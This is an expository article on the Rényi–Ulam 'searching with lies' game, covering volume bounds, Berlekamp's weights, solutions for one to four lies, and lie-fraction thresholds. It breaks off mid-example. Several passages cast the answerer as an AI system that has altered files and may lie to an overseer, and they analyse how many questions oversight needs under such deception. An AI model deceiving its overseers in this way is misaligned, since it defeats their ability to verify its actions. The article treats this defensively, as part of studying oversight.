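# Searching and questioning when the answerer may lie

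## What does it mean to search with a lying answerer?

In the Rényi–Ulam game, a questioner tries to identify one item among many by asking yes-or-no questions, and an answerer may reply falsely up to an agreed number of times. Mathematicians and computer scientists also study the game under the name "searching with lies", and many of them call the questioner Paul and the answerer Carole. Their main problem is to work out how many questions guarantee that Paul finds the item. Engineers met the same problem in a different form when sending messages over unreliable lines.

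### Twenty questions with an honest answerer

Without lies, this is the parlour game of twenty questions. Someone thinks of a number between one and a million. The questioner asks whether it is in the lower half, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats this with the rest. Twenty questions are enough, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, slightly more than a million. Nineteen are too few, because nineteen yes-or-no answers can form only 2^19 = 524,288 different sequences, so at least two numbers would produce the same sequence and the questioner could not tell them apart. In general, q honest answers can single out one item among N exactly when N is at most 2^q.

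*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 2004) distinguishes three kinds of question. A membership question is "Is the item in the set S?", where S is any collection of items the questioner chooses. Every yes-or-no question about the item can be put in this form ("Is it prime?" is a question about the set of primes). A comparison question is "Is the number less than y?", and a bit question is "Is the i-th binary digit of the number 1?" If the number is 11, which is 1011 in binary, the true answer is no to "Is it less than 8?", no to "Is the second digit from the left 1?", and yes to "Is it 3, 11 or 14?" For a million items there are only 20 different bit questions and 999,999 useful comparison questions, but 2^1,000,000 membership questions. Twenty well-chosen questions of any one kind are enough if the answerer is honest, but the choice of kind matters a good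 deal if the answerer may lie.

### What a single lie does

Suppose the number is 700,000 and the answerer may lie once. The questioner first asks "Is it less than 500,001?" and the answerer falsely says "yes". Every later answer is true, but the questioner is now searching the wrong half. The answerer says "no" to "Is it less than 250,001?", "no" to "Is it less than 375,001?", and "no" to every question after that, until the search ends at 500,000, the largest number in that half. The questioner can't detect the lie from the twenty answers, because an honest answerer thinking of 500,000 would have given the same ones. Halving is efficient because no question rechecks an earlier answer, which is also why it can't catch an error.

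The remaining candidates are easy to count if each question asks about one binary digit of the number. *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) does this for a search space of 2^20 numbers. After twenty questions, one number agrees with all the answers, and twenty others disagree with exactly one answer each. Any of these 21 numbers could be the right one, because the answerer may have lied once or not at all.

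### The rules

Before play begins, both players know the size N of the search space, the number q of questions, and the lie budget k, the largest number of lies the answerer may tell in the whole game. A lie is any false answer, whatever the motive. The answerer may lie at any point in the game, or not at all. The questioning is adaptive, meaning that the questioner may choose each question based on the earlier answers. In a common variant, the players fix a lie fraction r instead of k, and at most a fraction r of the answers may be false.

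The questioner wins if, after q questions, only one item could still be the truth. For each item, the questioner keeps a tally of the answers so far that contradict it, which is the number of lies the answerer must have told if that item is the truth. Once the tally passes k, the questioner can cross the item off. *Propositional Dynamic Logic for Searching Games with Errors* (Teheux, 2014) describes the same bookkeeping, with Pinocchio answering and Geppetto keeping the tallies.

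A questioning strategy solves the game only if it always finds the item, whichever one it is and wherever the lies fall. A strategy that fails against even one pattern of lies is a losing strategy, because the answerer can choose that pattern.

### The answerer need not have an item in mind

The answerer does not have to choose a number at the start, although the game is described that way. They can reply to each question in whatever way makes the search hardest, as long as at least one item is always consistent with the answers, given the allowed number of lies. If more than one such item remains at the end, the answerer wins.

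A small game shows this. There are four items, one permitted lie and four questions. The table gives each item's tally after each answer.

| Question and answer | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 1 or 2? Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it 1 or 3? Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (out) |
| Is it 1? No | 1 | 1 | 1 | out |
| Is it 2? No | 1 | 2 (out) | 1 | out |

Items 1 and 3 both survive. If the truth is 1, the third answer was the lie; if it is 3, the first answer was. The answerer can therefore name either item afterwards and have told only one lie. The third answer decided the game. After two answers, item 1 was the only item that neither answer contradicted, and a "yes" to "Is it 1?" would have contradicted items 2 and 3 a second time, ruling them out and ending the search. The "no" left all three items with one contradiction each and one question to go, and one question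 cannot separate three candidates. Different questions would not have guaranteed a win, since four items and one lie require five questions.

What a questioner can guarantee is the same whether or not the answerer commits to an item at the start. If an uncommitted answerer finishes with two items still possible, an answerer who had committed to one of them could have given the same answers within the same budget, and the questioner would still be unable to tell which item was correct. Conversely, a strategy that always leaves only one possible item against an uncommitted answerer also finds the item a committed answerer has chosen.

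Dropping the commitment also makes the game easier to analyse. Without a secret number, both players see all the questions, answers and tallies, and nothing depends on chance. In a game like this, with a fixed length and no draws, one player can always force a win. So for any N, q and k, either the questioner or the answerer has a winning strategy, and the mathematical task is to find out which.

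This is also why the game models a strategic opponent. Someone with a poor memory gives occasional wrong answers, most of which do little damage. The answerer in the table, by contrast, used up its allowance of lies at the one moment when doing so kept three items possible. Because the questioner has to prepare for this, allowing lies increases the number of questions needed even if the answerer never lies.

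### Repetition and majority vote

The obvious remedy is to repeat each question. If the answerer can lie at most k times, the questioner asks each question 2k+1 times and accepts the majority answer, which must be true because at most k of the answers are false. Finding one item among a million takes 20 yes-or-no questions when the answerer never lies, so with this method it takes 60 questions if the answerer may lie once and 100 if it may lie twice.

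The questioner can improve on plain repetition by asking about a digit a third time only when the first two answers disagree. Two matching answers must be true, since the answerer can lie only once, and for the same reason at most one digit can produce a disagreement. The total is therefore at most 20 × 2 + 1 = 41 questions. Dhagat and colleagues prove the general version, in which the answerer may lie up to k times. The questioner keeps asking about each digit until one of the two possible answers has come up k+1 times. That answer must be true, and every opposing answer was a lie, so there are at most k opposing answers across all the digits. The total for n binary digits is therefore at most (k+1)n + k. For a million items and five lies, that is 125 questions, against 220 for plain repetition.

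Both methods still need many questions because they protect every digit separately against the maximum number of lies, although the answerer can use each lie only once. A strategy that applies this limit to the search as a whole finds one item in a million, despite one lie, in 25 questions, compared with a baseline of 60.

### Rényi, Berlekamp and Ulam

Rényi, a Hungarian mathematician, first published the game in a 1961 paper on information theory. He took the idea from Bar Kokhba, the Hungarian form of twenty questions, and for many years hardly anyone noticed the paper. Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician, independently described the problem in his 1976 memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician*. He explains how to find a number up to a million by repeated halving, then writes, as quoted by Teheux, "suppose that one were allowed to lie once or twice", and asks how many questions one would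 need. Beluhov (2016) recounts in *Renyi-Ulam Games and Forbidden Substrings* that Ulam's version made the game popular. That version also prompted most of the later work. Andrzej Pelc settled the case of one lie in 1987, and other mathematicians followed with two lies and three.

Elwyn Berlekamp's *Block coding with noiseless feedback* (1964), an MIT doctoral thesis in electrical engineering, came between the two and was about communication rather than games. Berlekamp studied a noisy line from a sender to a receiver, with a perfect return line that shows the sender what has arrived. Engineers already knew that such feedback does not raise the noisy line's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. According to the thesis abstract, reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, there was some question whether feedback was useful at all. Berlekamp found that at low rates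 it makes errors in the decoded message substantially less likely. He also suggested using it to plan scientific experiments where the result of one trial can shape the next, which is close to a questioner choosing each question after hearing the last answer.

### A lying answerer and a noisy line

Berlekamp's problem and Ulam's are the same problem, and Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022) explain in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* how to translate between them. A sender transmits one of N possible messages bit by bit, and an adversary may flip some of the bits on the way. After each bit, the sender learns over the feedback line what the receiver got, so both always have the same record of received bits.

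The sender and receiver have also agreed in advance on a code, a rule that determines the sender's next bit from the message and the record so far. At any moment, the code splits the N messages into a group S, for which the sender would transmit a 1, and the rest, for which the sender would transmit a 0. Transmitting the next bit therefore amounts to answering the question "Is the message in S?", and a flipped bit is a false answer. Conversely, any questioning strategy can serve as a code. For example, a strategy that finds one of 2^20 items (about a million) with 25 questions despite one lie can also be used to send a 20-bit message in 25 bits, and the receiver can recover the message even if one bit is flipped.

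In the communication problem the sender is honest and the interference comes from outside, whereas in the game one player both knows the truth and corrupts the answers. The two look the same to the receiver, who in both cases gets only a string of bits, at most k of which are wrong. *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* (Dumitriu and Spencer, 2005) even uses "lie" and "error" interchangeably. The tallies also carry over to the communication problem. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta and Zhang, 2024) represents them as coins on a number line, one for each possible message, and a coin moves up one step whenever the received bit contradicts its message. This coin game goes back to the mathematicians Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler, who worked on searching with lies around 1990.

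Without a feedback line, the sender must transmit everything before knowing what has arrived. This corresponds to a game in which the questioner submits all the questions before hearing any answer, which is the setting of ordinary error-correcting codes. The equivalence also assumes that the return line is perfect, and Berlekamp warns in his abstract that noise on it may invalidate the results. In the game, this means that the answerer hears each question exactly as the questioner asked it. If the answerer mishears a question and replies falsely as a result, the reply counts as a lie and must fit within the budget.

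### The overseer's side of the table

Suppose a person wants to know which one of a million files an AI system has altered, and the system knows but may not answer honestly. The questioner is an overseer, either the person or a trusted program acting for them, and the answerer is the AI system. In the mathematics, a false answer counts as a lie whether it comes from deceit, confusion or a badly worded question, so the lie budget has to cover all three.

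The overseer, however, has no guaranteed limit on lies. In the game, both players accept the limit as a rule. Beluhov studies more unusual limits, such as forbidding certain patterns in the sequence of truths and lies, but the players agree on those beforehand too. No such agreement binds an AI system, and an answerer who may lie without limit can always prevent the search from succeeding, as Dhagat and colleagues note. For an overseer, then, k is an assumption about the system, and the search result is only as reliable as that assumption. The tallies at least show how strong an assumption a given conclusion requires. If the overseer asks about each of twenty binary digits three times and the three answers for each digit agree, the result is certain provided the system lied no more than twice. Three lies about the same digit would produce equally consistent answers but point to the wrong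 file.

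## How many extra questions does each lie cost?

Finding one item among a million takes 20 questions with no lies, 25 with one lie allowed, 29 with two and 33 with three, so the first lie adds five questions and the next two add four each. These totals are far below those of majority voting, and they depend on a way of counting that Berlekamp devised for noisy communication lines. As late as 1993, Auletta, Negro and Parlati wrote in *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies* that every known result depended on it.

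### Counting by tallies

The questioner already keeps a tally of contradictions for every item. A membership question may name any set, so items with the same tally are interchangeable, and the questioner only needs to know how many items have each tally. These numbers form the state vector (x₀, x₁, ..., xₖ), where xᵢ is the number of items that exactly i answers contradict. One more contradiction eliminates any of the xₖ items. The game starts at (N, 0, ..., 0), and the questioner wins once the entries add up to 1.

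Suppose the next question is "Is it in S?", and S contains vᵢ of the xᵢ items with tally i. A "yes" contradicts everything outside S. Those items move up one place, and the new state is

(v₀, v₁ + x₀ − v₀, v₂ + x₁ − v₁, ..., vₖ + xₖ₋₁ − vₖ₋₁).

A "no" contradicts everything inside S instead, and the same formula gives the new state, with xᵢ − vᵢ in place of vᵢ. In the four-item game from the previous section, the state started at (4, 0) and then became (2, 2), (1, 2), (0, 3) and finally (0, 2).

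### The weight of a state

An item with a low tally is harder to get rid of, because it can survive more of the answers still to come. Berlekamp's weight measures how much harder. With j questions left, an item with tally i stays in play as long as at most k − i of the remaining answers contradict it. The number of ways this can happen is

B(j, k − i) = C(j,0) + C(j,1) + ... + C(j,k−i),

where C(j,m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of j. That number is the item's weight, and the weight of a state is the sum over all the items still in play. (Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, credit the definition to Berlekamp.) If the answerer may lie once, an item that no answer contradicts weighs j + 1, and an item with one contradiction weighs 1.

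For any question, the weight after "yes" plus the weight after "no" equals the weight before the question, so the questioner can only choose how to divide that weight between the two answers. Take an item that can be contradicted m more times without being ruled out, with j questions left. One answer agrees with the item and leaves it with weight B(j−1, m). The other contradicts it and leaves it with weight B(j−1, m−1), or removes it if m is 0. These two weights add up to B(j, m), since every pattern of agreements and contradictions over j answers begins with one or the other. Adding up over all the items gives the result for the total weight.

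The answerer's best reply is now fairly obvious. They give whichever answer leaves the heavier state, so each question at best halves the weight. If the weight starts above 2^q, it is still above 2^(q−1) after one question and above 1 after all q of them. At that point every surviving item weighs exactly 1, so at least two items survive and the answerer has won. The questioner can therefore win only if

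N × (C(q,0) + C(q,1) + ... + C(q,k)) ≤ 2^q.

This is the volume bound. The four-item game violated it from the start:

| Questions left | State | Weight | Largest weight the questioner can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, 0) | 4 × 5 = 20 | 16 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 |
| 1 | (0, 3) | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |

Counting answer sequences gives the same inequality more directly. Under a fixed questioning strategy, each item can produce B(q, k) different answer sequences, one for every choice of which answers are false. If two items could produce the same sequence, the questioner could not tell them apart after hearing it. So no two items can share a sequence, and only 2^q sequences exist.

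Joel Spencer found another proof, which Osthus and Watkinson call very elegant. In it, the answerer chooses every reply by tossing a coin. Each item then survives with probability B(q, k)/2^q whatever the questioner asks, so the expected number of survivors is N × B(q, k)/2^q. If that is more than 1, some sequence of tosses must leave two or more items, so no questioning strategy wins every time. Since one of the two players can always force a win, that player must be the answerer.

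### Ulam's million

For a million items, the table compares the number of answer sequences that the items need with the number that exist.

| Lies | Questions | Sequences per item | Needed for a million items | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25 | 25,000,000 | 16,777,216 |
| 1 | 25 | 26 | 26,000,000 | 33,554,432 |
| 2 | 28 | 407 | 407,000,000 | 268,435,456 |
| 2 | 29 | 436 | 436,000,000 | 536,870,912 |
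| 3 | 32 | 5,489 | 5,489,000,000 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 3 | 33 | 6,018 | 6,018,000,000 | 8,589,934,592 |

So the questioner needs at least 25, 29 and 33 questions for one, two and three lies. This volume bound is exact in all three cases, though proving this took some years. For one lie, results by Rivest and colleagues and by Spencer had narrowed the answer to 25 or 26, and Pelc's *Solution of Ulam's problem on searching with a lie* (1987) proved that 25 is enough. Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc then proved that 29 questions are enough for two lies, and Negro and Sereno proved that 33 are enough for three.

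For one lie, Osthus and Watkinson enlarge the search space to 2^20 items, which can only make the game harder, and begin with 20 bit questions. Each question splits both classes of items exactly in half, so either answer leads to the same state and halves the weight. After these questions the state is (1, 20). With five questions left, it weighs 6 + 20 = 26, within the limit of 32.

We can call the single uncontradicted item the favourite. The questioner asks whether the truth is in a set made up of the favourite and 11 of the other 20 items. If the answer is "no", ten items remain, each with one contradiction. The lie must already have happened, so four rounds of ordinary halving finish the search. If the answer is "yes", the nine items outside the set drop out, leaving the favourite and 11 others. The questioner next asks about the favourite and four others. A "no" leaves eight items, which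 can be halved with the three remaining questions. A "yes" leaves the favourite and four others, and the questioner then asks about the favourite and one other. A "no" leaves four items and two questions, so halving works again. A "yes" leaves the favourite and one other item, and the questioner asks about the favourite alone. A "yes" then ends the search, while a "no" leaves two items, one question and no more lies.

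Whether the search space has a million items or 2^20 = 1,048,576 makes no difference with up to three lies, but it matters with four. For 2^20 items, 36 questions would require 69,952,602,112 answer sequences, more than the 68,719,476,736 that exist. The minimum is therefore at least 37, and Auletta and colleagues give a strategy that needs no more. They state their result for numbers up to a million, as in Ulam's problem. But a million items require only 66,712,000,000 sequences, so the volume bound does not rule out 36 questions, and their lower bound of 37 follows only for 2^20 items. Hill, Karim and Berlekamp (1998), in *The solution of a problem of Ulam on searching with lies*, later solved the 2^20 case for every number of lies.

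### When the volume bound is too low

Spencer gives a small example in which the volume bound holds but the questioner still loses. There are five items, five questions and one lie. The starting weight is 5 × 6 = 30, and the limit is 32. The first question must leave a weight of at most 16 whichever answer is given. Five items can't be split evenly, so the most even choice is to ask about a set of two. If the answer is "no", the three items outside the set have no contradiction and the two inside have one, so the state is (3, 2). Its weight is 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, which is one over the limit, and the answerer wins from there. Asking about a set of one item is worse, since "no" then leaves a weight of 21.

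The same calculation yields Pelc's exact rule for one lie. If N is even, the first question can divide the items equally, and q questions are enough exactly when N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q, which is the volume bound. If N is odd, the heavier side after the first question has (N + 1)/2 items without a contradiction and (N − 1)/2 with one. Their total weight must be at most 2^(q−1), which gives N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q − q + 1. Pelc proved that this slightly stricter condition is also sufficient, so in the one-lie game the volume bound can fall short only because the first question can't split an odd number of items equally. By this rule, searching among five, six, seven or eight items takes six questions.

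The volume bound has more exceptions as the number of lies grows. Auletta and colleagues report that Guzicki solved the game with two lies for every N, and that some values of N need one question more than the bound. Negro and Sereno (1992), in *Ulam's Searching Game with Three Lies*, solved the game with three lies when N is a power of two, where a few small powers need an extra question.

The possible error in the volume bound depends on how many answers may be lies. In *twenty questions*, a 2004 thread on a mathematics mailing list, McKay asked how many items 20 questions can distinguish if up to k answers are wrong. Another member replied with figures from a Berkeley thesis, found by computer search. The table compares these figures with the volume bound, rounded down.

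| Lies allowed in 20 questions | Volume bound on N | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 49,932 | 49,932 |
| 2 | 4,969 | 4,968 |
| 3 | 776 | 776 |
| 4 | 169 | 154 |
| 5 | 48 | 28 |
| 6 | 17 | 4 |

With up to three lies, the volume bound is off by at most one item. With six lies, it is more than four times too high. By then the search space is so small that the questioner can rarely split it evenly.

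### Spencer's theorem for a fixed number of lies

Spencer proved in 1992 that for any fixed k the volume bound is nearly exact once q is large. The largest N for which the questioner can win differs from 2^q/B(q, k) by at most a constant, which depends on k but not on q. Doerr, Lengler and Steurer give a weaker version in *The Interval Liar Game*: the questioner wins if N is at most 2^q/B(q, k), up to a factor that tends to 1 as q grows.

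The strategy relies on the last class, the xₖ items that one more contradiction would rule out. Each of these weighs 1, so the questioner can use them to balance the two sides of a division. At each turn, the questioner puts half of every other class into S, alternating between rounding up and rounding down when classes have an odd number of items. This leaves the two sides slightly unequal in weight, so the questioner then chooses how many last-class items to put in S to make them equal.

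Suppose the budget is two lies, 11 questions remain and the state is (3, 7, 1763). The weight is 3 × 67 + 7 × 12 + 1763 = 2048, which is 2^11, so the next question must split the weight evenly. The questioner puts two of the three first-class items and three of the seven second-class items into S. Having one more first-class item inside S than outside makes the "yes" weight C(10,2) = 45 larger than the "no" weight, and having one fewer second-class item inside reduces that difference by C(10,1) = 10, to 35. To balance this, the questioner puts 864 last-class items inside S and leaves 899 outside. "Yes" now leads to (2, 4, 868) and "no" to (1, 6, 902), and both weigh 1024.

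This fails if the last class is too small. The state (29, 8, 9) also weighs 2048, but putting 15 of the 29 and four of the eight into S leaves an imbalance of 45, which nine items of weight 1 cannot cancel. Spencer's main theorem therefore requires a large enough last class. The questioner wins if the weight is at most 2^q, the last class has more than c × q^k items (where c depends only on k), and q is large enough.

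At the start of an ordinary game the last class is empty, so the questioner pretends that it already contains the required number of items, which can only make the game harder. An item without a contradiction itself weighs about q^k/k!, so the imaginary items together weigh as much as a constant number of real ones, which gives the constant in the theorem. The questioner keeps balancing until at most one item remains outside the last class, then finishes much as in Ulam's game after the bit questions, by putting that item in S with enough of the others to balance it.

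### How the cost grows with the search space

For one lie and a search space of 2^n items, the minimum number of questions is the smallest q with q + 1 ≤ 2^(q−n). That gives 25 questions for n = 20, 107 for n = 100 and 1,010 for n = 1,000. Between n = 20 and n = 1,000, a search without lies becomes fifty times longer, while the number of extra questions needed to handle the lie rises from five to ten.

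Rivest and colleagues, whose paper appeared in full in 1980, found the general law. With logarithms to base 2, the number of questions is

log N + k log log N + O(k log k),

where the last term stands for an amount no larger than some constant times k log k. The lower half of the law follows from the volume bound, which says that q must be at least log N + log B(q, k). B(q, k) is the number of ways to place up to k lies among q answers. For small k it is about q^k/k!, so its logarithm is about k log q, and q itself is not far above log N. In other words, the answers have to identify the item, which takes log N bits of information, and they also have to reveal which of them were false, which takes about log q bits for each lie.

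For the upper bound, Rivest and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by replacing the items with points on a line. If the unknown is a real number between 0 and 1, the questioner can always find a comparison question that splits the weight equally. After q questions, the region that could still contain the number has total length B(q, k)/2^q, and no strategy does better. The region may have up to k + 1 separate pieces, but k more comparisons reduce it to one. For a list of N items, a strategy that uses only comparison questions therefore needs at most k more questions than the volume bound. This result narrowed the answer to Ulam's problem to 25 or 26 before Pelc settled it.

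If the questioner needs many extra questions because the lies could be anywhere, restricting where they can fall should reduce that number, and it does. Doerr and colleagues studied an answerer who may lie up to k times, but only within k consecutive rounds. The questioner then has to locate one stretch of rounds instead of k separate lies, and for large N about log N + log log N + k questions are enough. For a million items and ten lies, their bounds give exactly 40 questions. If the ten lies may fall anywhere, the volume bound shows that at least 56 are needed.

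The law of Rivest and colleagues is informative only when the number of lies, k, is small compared with log N. As k grows, the k log log N term becomes an overestimate. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, proved that the same algorithm needs at most a constant times (log N + k) comparisons, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

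Doerr and colleagues show that each allowed lie adds at least two questions. If the answerer always keeps the larger group free of contradictions, it takes at least log N − 1 questions to get down to two items with no contradictions. The answerer can then reply as if the first item were the truth for k questions and as if the second were for the next k. Both items then have k contradictions and remain possible, so at least one more question is needed to separate them. The total is at least log N + 2k.

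### When some items are likelier than others

So far every item has counted equally. Often the questioner has some idea where to look, and wants to keep the average number of questions low. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, study this version. An item x is the truth with probability μ(x), both players know these probabilities, and the answerer may lie up to k times in whatever way causes the most delay. Without lies, the best average lies between H(μ) and H(μ) + 1, where H(μ) is Shannon's entropy, the average of log(1/μ(x)). With lies it is roughly

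H(μ) + k × H₂(μ),

where H₂(μ) is the average of log log(1/μ(x)). If all N items are equally likely, this reduces to log N + k log log N.

Suppose an overseer is looking for one altered file. There is an even chance that it is one of 128 recently edited files, and otherwise it is one of 32,768 older ones. Each recent file then has probability 1/256 and each older one 1/65,536. H is half of 8 plus half of 16, which is 12, and H₂ is half of 3 plus half of 4, which is 3.5. If all 32,896 files were equally likely, the two figures would be about 15 and 3.9. Knowing which files are recent saves three questions on the search itself but less than half a question on each lie. (These are only the leading terms. The full formula has smaller ones, which matter in a search this short.)

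In the proof of the lower bound, the answerer scatters k lies at random over the early questions. A questioner who finds the item can then tell which answers were false, so the record of the game contains both the item and the positions of the lies. On average, the record must be at least as long as the information it contains, which is H(μ) bits for the item and about k × H₂(μ) more for the positions.

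The strategy that comes close to this bound uses a pattern from the search for 700,000, where every truthful answer after the lie was "no". Dagan and colleagues arrange the search so that truthful answers normally look like coin tosses, which makes a long run of identical answers suspicious. If an answer at depth d in the search is followed by about log d opposite answers in a row, the questioner returns to that point and asks again. An answer given k + 1 times at the same point is final. Each lie therefore wastes about log d questions before the questioner catches it. Since the search reaches an item x at a depth of about log(1/μ(x)), each lie adds about log log(1/μ(x)) questions.

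The strategy also works if the questioner has only estimates η of the true probabilities μ. The average number of questions then rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ and η, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, plus a smaller term that depends on k.

The questioner needs the full number of extra questions only for lies that the answerer actually tells, unlike in the game with a fixed number of questions. A lie that is allowed but not told adds at most a constant number of questions to the average, however large the search space. An overseer who is unsure how many lies to expect can therefore set k high and add few questions on average, provided the number of questions does not have to be fixed in advance.

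## What share of lies can be tolerated?

If the maximum number of lies is fixed, a questioner who can ask enough questions always wins, if only by repeating them. In a long interrogation, though, it may be more realistic to limit the share of false answers than their number. If up to 40% of the answers may be lies, 100 questions allow up to 40 lies and 1,000 questions allow up to 400. The questioner can no longer use up the lies by asking more questions, and it is not obvious that the search can succeed at all.

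### Three thresholds

Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, proved that a number of questions proportional to log N is enough if the lie fraction r is below a certain threshold, and that no number is enough if r is above it. The threshold is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on when the limit on lies applies and on whether the answerer sees all the questions first.

| Limit on lies | Threshold | With r exactly at the threshold |
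|---|---|---|
| At most ri lies among the first i answers, for every i | 1/2 | The answerer wins if there are three or more items |
| At most rq lies among all q answers | 1/3 | The answerer wins if there are five or more items |
| At most rq lies among all q answers, and the answerer sees every question first | 1/4 | The questioner can win, but needs a number of questions proportional to N |

Dhagat and colleagues give the borderline cases in the last column. They add that Lajos Pósa had obtained some of these results without publishing them.

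A prefix cap is a limit on lies that must hold after every answer, while a total cap applies only to the final count. The literature uses "linearly bounded" for both. Aslam and Dhagat use it for the prefix cap in *Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors*, while Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues (2018) use it for the total cap in *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors*.

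### One half, if the cap applies throughout

Under a prefix cap below one half, true answers outnumber lies throughout the game. The first answer must be true, because a lie there would make the share of lies 100%. The answerer can lie later, once it has given enough true answers to keep the share within the cap.

Suppose r is 0.4 and the first 100 answers were all true. The answerer now has 40 unused lies. If the questioner repeats a single question, the answerer can alternate between "yes" and "no", and after 400 repetitions each reply has come up 200 times. The cap for 500 answers is 200 lies, so either reply could still be true. The next repetition brings one of them to 201, which is over the cap, so that reply must be true. In general, the questioner can always learn the true answer to a question this way, but the total number of questions may grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r) each time.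 Here the factor is 5, and a search among a million items needs twenty such steps. The search is therefore possible by repetition, but it is impractical because 5^20 is about 95 trillion.

Aslam and Dhagat reduce the number of questions to a constant times log N, a result Spencer and Winkler proved independently. In Aslam and Dhagat's method, the questioner first repeatedly splits every group of items with equal tallies in half. After m questions, the number of items still within the cap is roughly N × B(m, rm)/2^m, the quantity behind the volume bound, plus a small excess from rounding. With a million items and r = 0.4, fewer than 300 are left after 690 questions. The questioner then lines up the remaining items by tally and asks about every other one until at most 20 remain, and only then uses repetition. Repetition is practical at this stage because the limit of 20 depends only on r, so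 a larger search space does not add to the number of halvings left.

At r = 1/2, repetition fails. Suppose there are three items. Whatever the first question is, at least two of them, say A and B, share the same true answer, and the answerer gives that answer. From then on, whenever a question separates A from B, the answerer contradicts B, then A, then B again, and so on. B has one contradiction after two answers, A has one after three, and B has two after four. Neither ever has more than half of the answers against it, so both remain possible however many questions are asked. Questions that do not separate A from B don't help, because the answerer can give the answer that fits both, which adds to the total without contradicting either.

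### One third, if only the final total counts

If only the total number of lies is capped, the answerer can lie as early as they like, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. Berlekamp had already proved this in his thesis. Gupta and Zhang describe the answerer's strategy, which again needs only three items.

Suppose the questioner asks 30 questions and the answerer may lie ten times. For any yes-or-no question, at least two of A, B and C have the same true answer. The answerer gives that answer, which contradicts at most one of the three items, so the three tallies total at most 30 after 30 questions. If the questioner spreads the contradictions evenly, each item ends with at most ten, which is within the limit on lies, and all three remain possible.

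The questioner may try to concentrate the contradictions instead. Suppose that after 24 answers A has four contradictions, while B and C have ten each. From then on, the answerer gives only answers that fit B, so B stays at ten. A gains at most one contradiction from each of the six remaining questions, so it also ends with at most ten, and the questioner cannot tell A from B.

When B reaches q/3 contradictions after t questions, C has at least as many, so A has at most t − 2q/3. Even if all q − t remaining answers contradict A, it ends with at most q/3. The argument also works for large q, so the answerer wins the same way with 3,000 questions and 1,000 lies.

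The theorem has five items rather than three because of rounding. A third of 20 is six and two thirds, so an answerer with a cap of 1/3 may tell only six lies in 20 answers, which gives the questioner a little slack. The computer search in the previous section showed that the questioner can then handle four items. The volume bound is even more misleading for larger searches. For a million items and r = 1/3, the inequality already holds at 245 questions, although no number of questions is enough. The bound counts answer sequences, but near r = 1/3 the outcome depends on the answerer's ability to protect a few items.

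This strategy does not work under a prefix cap below one half. If the questioner never makes A the odd one out, B and C reach ten contradictions each after 20 of the 30 answers. If B is the truth, half of those 20 answers were lies. A total cap allows this, because the answerer can make the remaining ten answers consistent with B.

So the order of the lies matters. At r = 0.4, an answerer who gives 60 true answers and then 40 false ones respects both caps, but one who gives the 40 false answers first respects only the total cap. An overseer therefore needs to know more than that a system lies in at most 40% of its answers. If the limit holds at every point in the session, the overseer can find one altered file among a million, but if it holds only for the session as a whole, no number of questions can guarantee finding the file. Dereniowski and colleagues also note that with a prefix cap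 the questioner need not decide in advance how many questions to ask.

### The odd-even ranking

Under a total cap, Spencer and Winkler's questioner wins for any r below 1/3 by ranking all the items by tally before each question, lowest first, with ties broken in any way. The questioner then asks whether the truth is in an odd-numbered place. A "yes" contradicts the items in even-numbered places, and a "no" contradicts those in odd-numbered places. The questioner updates the tallies after each answer.

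Either answer contradicts at least one of the three leading items, so, as Gupta and colleagues explain, the three leaders' combined tally rises by about one per question. The answerer's majority strategy shows that no questioner can force a faster rise. The rate is approximate because when a leader gains a contradiction, another item that has the leader's previous tally can take its place. This happens mostly at the start. With 2^20 items all starting at zero, each question halves the group that no answer contradicts, and the three leaders stay at zero for the first 18 questions.

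Now suppose there are a million items, 1,000 questions and 300 lies. If three items survived to the end, their tallies would total at most 900. The total is close to 1,000, so at most two can survive. Once only two are left, they hold places 1 and 2, and every answer contradicts exactly one of them. The last item to drop out had 301 contradictions, which leaves nearly 700 for the remaining two by the end of the game. At least one of them must have well over 300, so it drops out too. With 340 lies the argument fails, because three survivors could have 1,020 contradictions between them.

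Cooper and Ellis (2009), in *Linearly bounded liars, adaptive covering codes, and deterministic random walks*, model this kind of process as a machine that moves chips along a line. At each step, half of the chips at every position move one place left and half move one place right, and a fixed alternating rule decides where any leftover chip goes. The machine uses no randomness, but after t steps the number of chips at any position is within 12 log t of the average for a random walk, where each chip moves left or right by coin toss. Alternate picking therefore spreads the items out almost exactly as random questions would on average, without the risk of an unlucky draw.

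### Trusted and discarded answers

Dhagat and colleagues reach the same threshold with a method that is closer to ordinary halving and needs no ranking. The questioner keeps a chain of trusted "yes" answers, each of which places the truth in one half of the interval before it. The steps are:

1. Ask whether the truth is in the left half of the current interval. If the answer is "yes", add it to the chain and move to that half.
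2. If the answer is "no", ask about the right half. If the answer is "yes", add it to the chain and move there.
3. If both answers are "no", they contradict the trusted "yes" that led to the current interval. At least one of the three is a lie. Discard all three and go back to the previous interval.
4. Once the interval is a single number, keep asking about that number. Add each "yes" to the chain. Each "no" cancels the latest trusted "yes", and the questioner discards both.

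Here is the start of a search among the numbers 1 to 8. The truth is 6, and the answerer lies once.

| Question | Answer | What the questioner does |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in 1–4? | No | Keeps the answer on record |
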